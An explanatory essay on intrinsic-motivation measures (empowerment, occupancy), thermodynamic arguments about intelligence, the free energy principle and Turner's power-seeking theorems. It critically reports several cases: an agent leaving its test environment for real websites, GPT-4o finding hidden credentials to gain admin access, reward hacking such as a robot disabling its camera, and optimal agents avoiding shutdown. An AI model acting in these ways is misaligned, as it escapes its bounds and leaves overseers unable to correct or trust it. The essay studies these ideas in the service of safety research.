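Empowerment is a way of measuring options that separates what an agent can control from what merely happens to it. Researchers in artificial life introduced it in 2005, on psychological and evolutionary grounds. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, define it as the largest amount of information that an agent's actions A could carry about the state S′ that its sensors register afterward:

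E = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H(S′) is the entropy of the later state, and H(S′ | A) is the entropy that remains once we know the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the agent's actions. In a deterministic world H(S′ | A) is zero, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states. For example, an agent that can reach eight states has an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

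Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose an agent has eight buttons for eight rooms, but each button is equally likely to lead to the intended room or the next one. One bit of uncertainty remains after each press, so empowerment falls to 2 bits. If every button leads to a random room, all 3 bits remain uncertain and empowerment is zero, even though the agent could end up in any of the eight rooms.

An empowerment-maximizing agent moves to states from which it could do many different things, but the definition doesn't require it to do any of them. Salge and colleagues put such agents in a world of movable blocks, similar to the game *Minecraft*. The agents rearranged the blocks, and agents with different bodies left recognizably different structures. The designer still chooses the time horizon and the sensors. If the sensors record only location, for example, the agent prefers states from which it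 can influence its future location and is indifferent to everything else.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) connects empowerment with the causal entropic force. Its measures are based on the information that a sequence of actions carries about a later sequence of states, and they differ in the lengths of the two sequences and the gap between them. If the agent acts only at the first step, the result is a variant of causal path entropy that counts the effects of the agent's action but not the spread due to noise.

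They also give a formula for weak actions and Gaussian noise:

C = max ½ Σ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ)

Each ρᵢ measures how strongly a push in one direction affects later states, and each σᵢ is the share of a fixed amount of effort that goes to that direction. With one direction and one unit of effort, C is 0.35 when ρ is 1 and 2.31 when ρ is 100 (in natural logarithms). Empowerment is therefore high wherever small pushes have large effects, as they do when a pole is upright. The controller that Tiomkin and colleagues built on this calculation balances a pole without any reward for it. Kappen's objection doesn't apply to this result, because the variety comes from the controller's own actions.

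### The maximum occupancy principle

Empowerment measures what an agent could do. The maximum occupancy principle is about what it actually does. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents try to pass through as many different sequences of actions and states as possible. Their agent maximizes

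V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

H(A | sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action at time t, and H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) is the randomness of what follows that action. The weights α and β set how much each matters, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count less. The best policy has the form of a Boltzmann distribution:

π(a | s) ∝ exp( [β H(S′ | s, a) + γ E V(s′)] / α )

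Here α acts as the temperature, and the expected future value V(s′) of the next state is part of the term that corresponds to negative energy in physics. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this policy is optimal for their objective. The proof doesn't show that any animal or trained network has that objective.

The table shows how the two measures differ in three imaginary rooms. Values are in bits for a single step, with α = 1 and the agent choosing every lever equally often.

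| Room | Empowerment | Occupancy, β = 0 | Occupancy, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levers, each leading to its own place | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 levers, all leading to the same place | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 levers, each leading to one of 16 places at random | 0 | 2 | 6 |

An agent that maximizes empowerment chooses the first room. One that maximizes occupancy prefers the eight useless levers if β is 0 and the lottery if β is 1.

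Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found similar contrasts in their simulations. In a grid of four rooms with food in the corners, the occupancy agent wandered through all the rooms and returned to the food when its energy ran low. An empowerment agent that looked five steps ahead kept alternating between the middle of a room and the food. On the cart, the empowerment agent held the pole close to upright, while the occupancy agent kept swinging it from side to side. In a room where movements had random results, an occupancy agent with a positive β could be attracted by the noise, but one that gave enough weight to the distant future tended to leave to find food. Salge and colleagues expect empowerment-maximizing agents to avoid noise because it reduces their control.

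So two principles can both be described as keeping options open, yet imply opposite behavior. Someone who predicts that an intelligent AI system will keep its options open still has to say which quantity it will maximize, over what horizon, and why its training would have led it to do so.

The balanced pole is also weak evidence about an agent's objective, since the same behavior can come from maximizing empowerment or from an ordinary reward for survival. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained another agent with a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive, and it kept the pole near upright too, because that was the safest position.

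The occupancy principle is sensitive to how the designer describes the available actions. Suppose the designer splits every lever press into "press gently" and "press hard", which have the same effect. The entropy of the agent's actions can now rise by one bit, while its empowerment stays the same. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues discuss a related choice, which is to measure action entropy relative to a uniform distribution over the actions available in a state. The formula then subtracts the logarithm of the number of actions, and the agent loses its preference for states with many actions.

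Survival also depends on the setup. A dead agent in these simulations has one action, staying where it is, so death has no entropy and the agent avoids it. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that this division into states and actions contains a hidden survival constraint, and that the agent's apparently purposeful behavior depends on it. The formula supports this, since an agent with a large enough β might seek out death if the designer modeled it as a state in which the agent's remains drifted at random. Kiefer treats both principles, together with the free energy principle, as forms of entropy maximization under constraints. That seems a fair description of the mathematics, but it means that much of such an agent's behavior depends on the constraints.

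### Empowerment in language-model agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measure a version of empowerment in language models that act over many steps, for example by browsing websites. They measure how much an agent's actions reveal about later states under its actual policy, rather than under the best possible distribution over actions. They estimate this from transcripts, using neural networks that learn to recognize when two differently worded texts describe the same situation.

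Song and colleagues hypothesize that empowerment indicates general ability. They cite a theoretical result that empowerment gives a lower bound on an agent's average reward if rewards are spread uniformly over states. Rewards in actual tasks needn't be spread that way, so the researchers compare empowerment and average reward in experiments.

In small puzzles, empowerment and reward rose and fell together. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle. They then tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on simulated websites. In three of the four kinds of site, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. Shopping tasks showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the difficulty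 lay in reasoning about prices rather than moving around the site. Across all the website results, the correlation was only 0.39.

The exceptions show that the measure leaves out whether a model's influence is useful for its task. Qwen2.5-32B had fairly high empowerment on a copy of Reddit but did badly at the tasks. In 40% of its attempts, it left the test environment for real websites such as Reddit itself, where it could reach many pages that were useless for its task. In a simulated customer-service job for a shop, the smaller models had higher empowerment than the larger ones because they made up invalid commands that produced a variety of error messages, which the estimate counted as influence. These models are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the correlations may not hold for current ones.

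Song and colleagues also ran a test more relevant to safety. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so that an agent had to find the username and password on a hidden page and log in with them. GPT-4o with a memory of its previous step succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when it entered valid credentials and −0.094 bits when it entered invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative figure comes from the approximation. The estimate was therefore higher when the agent gained access to much more of the system, though no one had told the software that logins matter. A monitor could use the estimate to flag such moments.

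None of this shows that GPT-4o had empowerment as a goal, since it needed to log in to do its assigned work. Testing for such a goal would mean offering an agent access that its task doesn't require, or a task it can do better by giving up access. The usual training of language models doesn't reward empowerment or occupancy as such, and reinforcement learning often makes a model's choices less varied. A trained agent may still keep options open because they help with its tasks, but that is a different argument, which doesn't rely on an entropic force.

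### Dissipation and effective accelerationism

A broader claim is that the second law of thermodynamics favors intelligence. Living things take in concentrated energy, such as sunlight or food, and release it as heat, which raises the entropy of their surroundings. Intelligent creatures can find and use more energy, so, on this view, physics pushes the world toward greater intelligence.

The physicist Jeremy England supplied the best-known scientific version. His starting point is a relation that holds for a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T, even when an outside source is driving it:

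P(path) / P(reversed path) = exp(Q/kT)

Q is the heat that the system releases along the path, and the reversed path is the same sequence of states with both the order and the drive run backward. If a change releases 10 kT of heat, it is about 22,000 times as likely as its exact reverse. Matter that happens to absorb energy from the drive and release it as heat may therefore get stuck in its new arrangement. England argues that over many such steps, the matter can come to look well adapted to absorbing energy from that particular source. He calls this dissipative adaptation.

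The relation compares the probability of a change with that of its reverse, and is much less informative about which of two different changes will happen. Suppose one path releases 10 kT of heat and its reverse has a probability of one in a billion. Another releases only 5 kT, but its reverse has a probability of one in a million. The forward probabilities are then about 0.00002 and 0.00015, so the path that releases less heat is about seven times as likely. The likelihood of an arrangement therefore depends on how easily matter can reach it as well as on how much heat is released on the way. Dissipative adaptation is a hypothesis about when certain driven systems will organize themselves, and researchers can test it on particular chemicals or materials, but it doesn't imply that those systems will become intelligent.

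The principle of maximum entropy production holds that a system far from equilibrium settles into whichever available state produces entropy fastest. Wissner-Gross and Freer describe their force as an extension of this principle from the present moment to a stretch of future time, and they mention the principle's use in theories of how planets develop and life emerges. Salge and colleagues reasonably call the principle hypothesized. Under the second law, total entropy doesn't fall, but it need not rise as fast as possible.

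Simple systems can do the opposite. Connect two equal resistors of 1 ohm in series across 2 volts, and let V be the voltage at the point between them. The heat they produce, in watts, is

V² + (2 − V)²

The circuit settles at V = 1, where it produces 2 watts of heat. This is the minimum; V = 0, for example, would give 4. Because everything is at the same temperature, this is also the state of least entropy production. Supporters of the maximum principle can reply that they mean systems with many possible steady states, such as a turbulent atmosphere, and simple climate models based on the principle have had some success. But then the principle holds only under certain conditions, and anyone who applies it to technology or AI has to show that those conditions are met.

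Effective accelerationism, an online movement that started in 2022, uses this physics to argue for faster technological progress. Its founders, among them the physicist Guillaume Verdon, describe a thermodynamic bias toward larger and smarter civilizations that capture more energy, and say the movement aims to follow the "will of the universe". On this view, developing AI faster cooperates with a natural tendency, and trying to slow it down is futile or harmful.

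Entropy production is a poor guide to intelligence. A server and a heater that each draw 1 kilowatt both turn that electricity into heat. In a room at 293 kelvin, each adds about 3.4 joules per kelvin of entropy every second, whether the server is designing a vaccine or repeating the same calculation. A supporter might answer that intelligence matters in the long run because it can release energy that would otherwise stay unused, such as the energy in uranium, and that civilizations which do this will outgrow the others. That claim needs evidence about how civilizations or AI systems compete, because the second law is compatible with these civilizations either outgrowing the others or collapsing.

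Even if growing energy use were inevitable, that wouldn't make it good or mean that an AI system would want it. Gravity pulls rocks downhill, but that is no reason to cause landslides. The second law holds both in futures where people flourish and in futures where AI systems have replaced them, so it can't help us choose between them.

### What physics does limit

Thermodynamics does place firm limits on AI hardware. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum cost in heat. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2. Resetting it to 0 removes that entropy from the memory, and by the second law the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, this means a release of heat of at least

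Q = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the bound is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A bit that is 0 with 90% probability, like the bent coin, has less entropy to remove, so its minimum is about 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

These assumptions hold for computer memory, so Landauer's bound is a derived result. With 1 watt of power, a computer at 300 kelvin can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ random bits per second. Present hardware is far from this limit. NVIDIA's H100, a chip widely used for AI, draws up to 700 watts and can do about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is about 240 million times the bound for a single bit, although one operation erases many bits. The bound applies only to erasure, so a computer that kept enough information to run every step backward could in principle use less energy.

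An engineer can use Landauer's bound to rule out a design, and a forecaster can use it to show that some amount of ordinary computation would need more energy than is available. But the bound doesn't show what a model will steer toward. If someone retrains a network that refuses dangerous requests so that it complies, and it still runs on the same chips with the same number of operations, the minimum energy needed to run it doesn't change.

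## The free energy principle

Landauer's bound applies only to hardware, but the neuroscientist Karl Friston has tried to derive behavior from physics. His free energy principle began as a theory of the brain, and he later extended it to anything that stays distinct from its surroundings, from a bacterium to a person. Roughly, the principle is that the inside of such a thing behaves as if it were inferring what is happening outside. If this is true of everything that stays distinct from its surroundings, it is also true of a running AI system.

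### From a boundary to inference

Many theories in biology ask what a thing must do in order to exist. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, turn this around and ask what a thing must do if it exists. They describe the world as a large set of variables x that change under regular forces f and random noise ω:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

They then look for a boundary. External states belong to the surroundings and internal states to the thing itself. Between them lie sensory states, which the outside influences, and active states, which the inside influences. The sensory and active states form a Markov blanket if, once we know them, the internal states tell us nothing more about the external ones:

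p(external, internal | blanket) = p(external | blanket) × p(internal | blanket)

A guard in a sealed room sees the street only through a camera and can affect it only with a light switch. If the camera picture and the switch's position form a Markov blanket, anyone who knows both can learn nothing more about the street from the guard's thoughts.

The next assumption is a steady state, in which the probability distribution over states stays the same, though the variables may still circulate like the cars on the ring road. A thing in a steady state spends most of its time in a few characteristic conditions, such as a body temperature near 37°C. The surprise of a state with probability p is −ln p, so rare states have high surprise. Noise keeps scattering the variables, so the distribution can stay the same only if the regular forces tend to bring them back toward probable states.

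For each state of the blanket, there is an average internal state and a probability distribution over what is outside. Friston treats the average internal state as encoding that distribution. When the blanket changes, both change, so the thing looks as if it were updating its beliefs on new evidence. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2022), in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, stress that "belief" here means only a probability distribution, which a bacterium can have without thinking.

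### Variational free energy with two states

Suppose a bacterium has one receptor. Food is nearby half the time, and the receptor fires with probability 0.8 if there is food and 0.2 if there isn't. The receptor has just fired. The probability that food is nearby and the receptor fires is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the probability that there is no food and it fires is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The correct belief is therefore that food is nearby with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

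Variational free energy gives a score to any belief q, correct or not:

F = E_q[−ln p(state, observation)] − H(q)

The first term corresponds to energy and H(q) is the entropy of the belief q, so the expression has the same form as free energy in physics, E − TS, with the temperature T set to 1.

| Belief that food is nearby | Energy | Entropy | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.609 | 0.693 | 0.916 |
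| 0.8 | 1.194 | 0.500 | **0.693** |
| 1 | 0.916 | 0 | 0.916 |

F is lowest at the correct belief. Being certain of food scores exactly as badly as being undecided, because certainty lowers the energy but gives up all the entropy. The same quantity can also be written as

F = −ln p(observation) + D(q ‖ correct belief)

where D, the relative entropy, is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. So F can never be lower than the surprise of the observation, which is −ln 0.5 = 0.693 here.

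This makes F useful in practice. Calculating the surprise exactly means adding up every possible cause of an observation, which is hopeless if there are very many. It is often feasible to calculate F for a particular belief and then improve the belief step by step. Machine learning researchers do this routinely, under the name of maximizing the "evidence lower bound", which is −F. (Bayesian learning theory has a free energy of similar form in which the unknowns are a network's weights.)

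The inequality between F and surprise is a derived result that holds for any belief, so it doesn't show that a particular bacterium or neural network has beliefs with a low F.

### Active inference and where the goals come from

Changing a belief can lower the free energy F only to the level of the surprise. To lower it further, the system has to change what it observes. Someone who feels far too hot, for example, can move into the shade, where their next sensations will be less surprising. Active inference is the theory that perception and action both serve to lower free energy.

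To choose between plans, an active inference agent needs a score for observations it hasn't made yet. A common choice is the expected free energy:

G(plan) = −(expected information gain) − E[ln p̃(observation)]

The information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about the state of the world. The distribution p̃ gives high probability to the observations the agent is supposed to seek. In a simple version, the agent picks each plan with probability proportional to exp(−G). This is a Boltzmann distribution with G in place of energy. The optimal policy in penalized fine-tuning has a related form.

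The first term makes the agent seek information. Suppose it can look at one of two screens, each showing red or green, and doesn't prefer either color. One screen reveals which of two equally likely situations the agent is in, and the other flickers at random. G is 0 for the informative screen and 0.693 for the random one, so the agent picks the informative screen twice as often as the random one. An agent that maximizes occupancy could favor the random screen instead.

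The second term contains the goals. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms it knows well, so it has nothing to learn. The first feels warm on 90% of visits and the second on 10%. The modeler sets p̃ to 0.9 for warm and 0.1 for cold. G is then 0.33 for the first room and 2.08 for the second, and the agent picks the first room 85% of the time. If the modeler swaps the two numbers in p̃ and changes nothing else in the equations, the agent picks the second room 85% of the time.

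Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) acknowledge in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that, when people apply the principle, whoever builds the model specifies the desired steady state. They write it down as prior probabilities in a generative model, which is a joint distribution over causes and observations. Critics have long asked why creatures that avoid surprise don't shut themselves in a dark, quiet room. Defenders answer that such a room would be very surprising to a creature that expects regular meals and company. This answer is consistent, but it means that the creature's goals come from the particular expectations we give it. Similarly, learning that an AI system performs active inference wouldn't tell us which observations it prefers, which is most of what we want to know.

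Finding a preference that fits an agent's choices between two rooms does not test the model, because some preference would reproduce any percentage except 0 and 100. If the agent picks the first room 70% of the time, for example, a preference of 0.74 for warmth fits exactly. Baez and Pollard can likewise find "energies" for any list of probabilities. To get a prediction, we have to keep the preference fixed and change the rooms. For two new rooms that feel warm on 60% and 40% of visits, the same preference implies that the agent will pick the warmer one 55% of the time. If the agent still picks it 70% of the time, this model is wrong. Even a correct prediction would not favor active inference over ordinary reward-seeking, because an agent with a reward of ln p̃ for each observation and the same randomness would make the same choices. The two theories predict different choices when there is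 something to learn.

### Does the derivation hold?

An engineer can build an agent that minimizes free energy without relying on the free energy principle. The claim that systems nobody designed this way also behave as if they minimize free energy depends on Friston's derivation, and the best-known early version of that derivation has errors.

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) found that Friston and his followers had used two definitions of a Markov blanket as if they were equivalent. Under one, the inside and the outside don't influence each other directly. The other is the statistical condition given above. Neither implies the other. In one of their counterexamples, which has a single variable of each kind, the external and internal variables don't directly influence each other. Yet in the steady state they still have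 a correlation of about 0.15 once the sensory and active variables are known, while the statistical condition requires zero.

For example, the guard may remember that a van parked outside an hour ago, just beyond the camera's current view. His memory then contains information about the street that the current picture doesn't.

In his original lemma, Friston claimed that internal and active states move so as to reduce a free energy, calculated from beliefs that the internal states encode. Biehl and colleagues give examples of systems that have both kinds of blanket but for which no such beliefs exist, and show that where the beliefs do exist, they can be badly wrong. In the original proof, Friston argued that the gap D between the encoded belief and the correct one has zero slope, and concluded that the gap itself must be zero. This doesn't follow, because a constant gap has zero slope whatever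 its size.

Friston and colleagues replied to a preprint of this critique. They accept that the two definitions differ and say that the principle applies only when both hold. They also accept that the gap can be large, but argue that its size doesn't matter because adding a constant to F doesn't change its slopes, though they concede that nothing guarantees a constant gap. They describe the internal states that encode beliefs as averages for a given blanket state, so it is only on average that the system looks as if it were doing inference. Biehl and colleagues regard this as a different proposal, which avoids their counterexamples but has its own problem. The average internal state is a function of the blanket state, so it isn't clear why we should attribute the belief to the internal states instead of the blanket.

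Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how many systems meet the assumptions. They studied simple linear systems with weak influences between the parts, where they could do the calculations explicitly. The blanket condition comes fairly close to holding in these systems. If every influence has a strength of 0.1, the quantity that a blanket requires to be zero is about 0.005, on a scale where each variable's own term is about 1. The version of the derivation they examined also requires zero circulation between the four groups of states, but with the same influences the circulation is about 0.05, ten times as large.

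To remove it, they had to make the influences between groups symmetrical and cut some of them. The senses then no longer affect the inside directly, and actions no longer affect the outside directly. That is a strange design for an animal, although Friston and colleagues suggest that a simple cell might have it, with sensory molecules on its surface and active filaments underneath. Friston and colleagues also allow a more general arrangement, with circulation between the outside and the senses and between the inside and the active states. Aguilera and colleagues don't see how free energy minimization follows from that arrangement.

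Their other objection would apply even if every system met the assumptions. An average over many histories can be a poor guide to what one system does next. Similarly, they argue, if we knew that organisms in some setting maximize, on average, the number of genes they pass on, we still couldn't predict how a particular animal will behave. In one of their examples, a system spirals in toward its resting point while the average flow, calculated separately for each blanket state, points away from it.

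### Rare or everywhere?

Heins and Da Costa (2022) point out in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* that whether suitable systems are rare depends on which systems we expect to meet, which is again the problem of choosing a measure. They work out exact conditions for a blanket when the steady state is a bell curve in many dimensions. These conditions require certain sums of products to equal zero. If each part of a system interacts with only a few neighbors, most of the numbers in those sums are zero. For example, if two lists of ten numbers each have three nonzero entries in random places, there is a 29% chance that none of those entries line up, which makes the sum of products zero. With three nonzero entries in lists of a thousand, the chance is 99%. Heins and Da Costa leave open whether real systems are local enough for this to work.

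Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, is more confident. He is replying to Raja and colleagues, who had argued that some interesting systems have no blanket. He cites a proof by Dalton Sakthivadivel that the probability of finding a "soft" blanket between two parts of a system approaches 1 as the system grows. A soft blanket may leak a little, but the leak shrinks as the system gets larger. Ramstead grants that Raja and colleagues are largely right about the limits of the steady-state version.

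If he is right, the principle is more general but less useful for telling systems apart. It would fit storms as well as AI models, so a good fit would hardly be evidence that a model has goals.

A newer version considers whole histories instead of a steady state. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, agree that systems without direct influence between inside and outside generally don't have a blanket in their steady state, but they do have one if we condition on the boundary's entire history. Someone who has watched all the camera footage and knows every time the guard used the switch has seen the van too. This version avoids the earlier errors and lets a boundary move or change its material, as a flame does. Beck and Ramstead built an algorithm that finds such boundaries in data, and it correctly labeled the parts of a burning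 fuse and a simulated cell.

### An empirical claim or a modeling language

Most of the principle's defenders no longer present it as a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. Friston and colleagues call it almost tautological and compare it to the principle of least action in mechanics, which provides the equations for a particular ball only after we specify the forces. Similarly, they say, someone who commits to a specific generative model has a specific theory, which can be false. Ramstead and colleagues likewise describe a modeling method that starts from a stipulated definition of a "thing".

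That position is reasonable, and it answers the complaint that nothing could refute the principle. The drawback is that each active inference model then needs its own record of correct predictions. Physicists trust least action because the forces they put into it have led to a long series of them, but the success of an active inference model of human eye movements is no evidence about a language model. People also move easily from using the method to making the stronger claim. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022), a commentary, discusses a warning by Bruineberg and colleagues about this. Using a blanket as a tool for analyzing a system doesn't establish that the system has a real boundary there.

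Seth and colleagues think there is a continuum between tool and reality, and they usefully distinguish being a model from having one. An observer can regard a Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates a steam engine's speed, as a model of the engine, but the governor doesn't contain a model that it uses to make inferences. They suggest that the claim that a system has a model is justified if it leads to predictions we wouldn't otherwise have made.

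### Are language models active inference agents?

A language model has an unusually clear boundary, because during a conversation its only contact with the world is the text it receives and produces. It isn't in a steady state, since the text keeps growing and the conversation ends, so the version of the principle based on histories fits better. But the weights carry information about the world from training that the conversation may not reveal, so even in this version we have to treat the weights as known, along with the text.

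The blanket then exists, but we learn little from it. Beck and Ramstead show that the statistics of the boundary determine the agent's policy, meaning the probability of each action given earlier observations. For a language model, that is the probability of each output given the text so far, which the network already calculates. They also count two systems as the same type if their boundaries behave alike, whatever is inside, and note that this classification depends on the environment. The two coding agents from earlier are therefore the same type as long as every test is sound, even though their goals differ.

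Training offers a more substantive comparison, because the pretraining loss measures how surprising the next piece of text is under the model, so pretraining does reduce surprise. In *Predictive Minds* (2023), Jan Kulveit, Clem von Stengel and Roman Leventov argued that language models fit the theory of active inference except that they lack a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the results. They expected this loop to close, and thought this could create a drive to reduce prediction error by changing the world. In *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025), Kiefer imagined a powerful predictor that commandeers resources so that it receives only easily predicted inputs, and remarked that this is politely called active inference.

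AI agents now run commands, read the results and decide what to do next, so their outputs affect some of their later inputs. But it doesn't follow that they prefer predictable results. In pretraining, the text is fixed in advance and the model's predictions don't affect what comes next, so no update rewards it for making its inputs easier to predict. Reinforcement learning does reward actions, but for passing tests or pleasing people, not for making later text predictable. A preference for predictable inputs could still arise as a side effect, but this is a hypothesis to test, and the free energy principle doesn't justify assuming it by default.

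### Kiefer's objection to digital agents

Kiefer doubts that today's AI systems are agents. He accepts that living things maximize entropy under constraints, but argues that this has to happen in the hardware. He thinks random physical fluctuations in a brain partly make up its beliefs and desires. A digital computer works only because its circuits suppress such fluctuations, so that a 0 stays a 0. Even its "random" numbers usually come from a deterministic procedure. A program that minimizes free energy on such a machine therefore simulates the relevant thermodynamic process without undergoing it. Kiefer concludes that digital agents can have something like knowledge but no motivation of their own.

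He concludes from this that we should expect reward hacking, and more of it as agents become more capable. An agent with no motives except its encoded reward has no reason to resist an easy way to get it. For example, a cleaning robot could switch off its camera so that it registers no mess.

The description of the hardware is accurate, but the prediction doesn't depend on it. Developers often reward something slightly different from what they want, and training can reinforce behavior that exploits the difference, whatever chip it runs on. Kiefer also assumes that a capable agent will pursue its reward, which Turner disputes. And people, who have the thermodynamics Kiefer requires, sometimes do much the same thing through drugs. Kiefer calls this pathological in humans because they have other sources of motivation. If so, the number and kind of motives explain the difference between humans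 and AI at least as well as the hardware does.

Kiefer's account also leaves open what an agent values. He considers plankton deeply aligned with human beings because they too can value something. A chess program steers toward checkmate whether or not it has desires. If goals are what a system's behavior steers toward, digital systems can have dangerous goals without being agents in Kiefer's sense.

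### Possible tests

Researchers could test whether a trained agent seeks predictable inputs by letting it choose between sources of text that don't affect its reward. One source would be repetitive, another would be random characters, and a third would be unfamiliar but informative about a question the agent can't yet answer. Researchers could calculate the surprise of each from the agent's own probabilities. An agent that only minimizes surprise should choose the repetitive source, and keep choosing it even when that slightly reduces its reward. An active inference agent with no preference among the texts should choose the informative one. An agent that only maximizes reward should show no stable preference, and should switch as soon as another source gives more reward. The researchers would have to fix the preferences p̃ before looking at the results, then compare the fitted model on new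 tasks with a simple reward model that has the same number of parameters.

Kiefer's argument is harder to test. He mentions replacing software random numbers with ones from physical noise as a first step toward the right kind of hardware. But if the two sources have the same statistics, the model's word probabilities and its rate of reward hacking won't change. A better experiment would be to train similar networks with the same flawed reward on ordinary chips and on chips that compute with their own thermal noise. Less reward hacking on the noisy chips would support Kiefer, unless a digital simulation of the same noise had the same effect. In that case, the remaining disagreement would be about whether the system truly values anything, not about what it will do.

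## Theorems that optimal agents tend to seek power

We can predict little about an agent's behavior from the free energy principle until we specify what the agent prefers. Other researchers try to predict some of an agent's behavior without knowing its goals, on the grounds that some means are useful for almost any end.

### Instrumental convergence

An AI system with an unpredictable final goal might still have predictable intermediate ones. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares such systems to drivers, who have many different destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel. Steve Omohundro made a similar suggestion in 2008, and in 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its usual form. According to the thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things that would raise their chance of success for a wide range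 of goals and situations. The usual candidates are survival, resources, information, greater intelligence and protecting one's goals from change, all of which give an agent power in a broad sense.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) bases its argument on the usefulness of power for pursuing objectives, not on an assumption that AI systems will resemble people, who may seek power because evolution favored it. Carlsmith also allows that training AI systems out of unintended power-seeking may not be very hard if developers actively try, which evolution never did.

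Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that informal versions of the argument need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. In reinforcement learning theory, this could be defined precisely as increasing the reward an agent can expect to collect.

### Power in a Markov decision process

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to turn the thesis into mathematics. It uses Markov decision processes with finite sets of states and actions, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action. The agent can see the whole state. A reward function R assigns a number to every state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.5, a reward one step ahead counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps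 ahead counts a quarter as much. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can achieve starting from state s.

The power of a state is then roughly its average optimal value over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

E is an average over some distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't influence, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

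Suppose a robot can either switch itself off permanently or enter a corridor with three rooms, pick one and stay there permanently. Each state gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1. Shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. The corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws. Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks power compared with another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much power. By this definition, staying on seeks power compared with switching off.

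Empowerment ranks the two states the same way, at log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits for the corridor and 0 for shutdown. But it needs a time horizon, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which a state's empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even. Their own measure uses the agent's discount rate instead.

### What "most" means

Take any reward function and shuffle which state gets which reward. All the versions that shuffling can produce make up the orbit of that reward function. In the theorems, A beats B for "most" reward functions if, for every R,

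(number in the orbit of R for which A beats B) ≥ (number for which B beats A)

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote within each orbit, which A must never lose. (Power is already an average over reward functions, so for statements about power they shuffle whole distributions in the same way.)

The proofs work by swapping rewards between states. Suppose action A leaves the agent with a copy of every option it would have after action B, made up of different states in the same arrangement. If a reward function favors B, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives a reward function that favors A. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so at least as many favor A as favor B. The result holds at every discount rate, provided the agent can't reach these states by some other route.

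Few environments contain exact copies of this kind. Turner and colleagues therefore prove another theorem for agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. That average depends only on the state or cycle of states where the agent ends up. For any particular state, most reward functions make it optimal to end up elsewhere if other options are available. The agent may still pass through that state on the way, but it can't leave shutdown, so for most reward functions it has to avoid shutdown entirely. In the video game *Pac-Man*, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, because death leads to one final screen and survival leads to thousands of other possibilities.

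An action can lead to more power without being the best choice for most reward functions. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and going northeast leads to one with a power of 2/3. Yet northeast is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because north is a detour on the way to most of the states worth reaching. Similarly, someone who only accumulated money and never spent it would achieve few goals.

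These theorems cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Turner and colleagues say the results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjecture that optimal agents who care enough about the future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Four end states

The rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the robot's four end states (shutdown and the three rooms) in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Shutdown gets the top reward in 6 of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. If the robot maximizes average reward, staying on is therefore optimal in 18 of the 24 cases.

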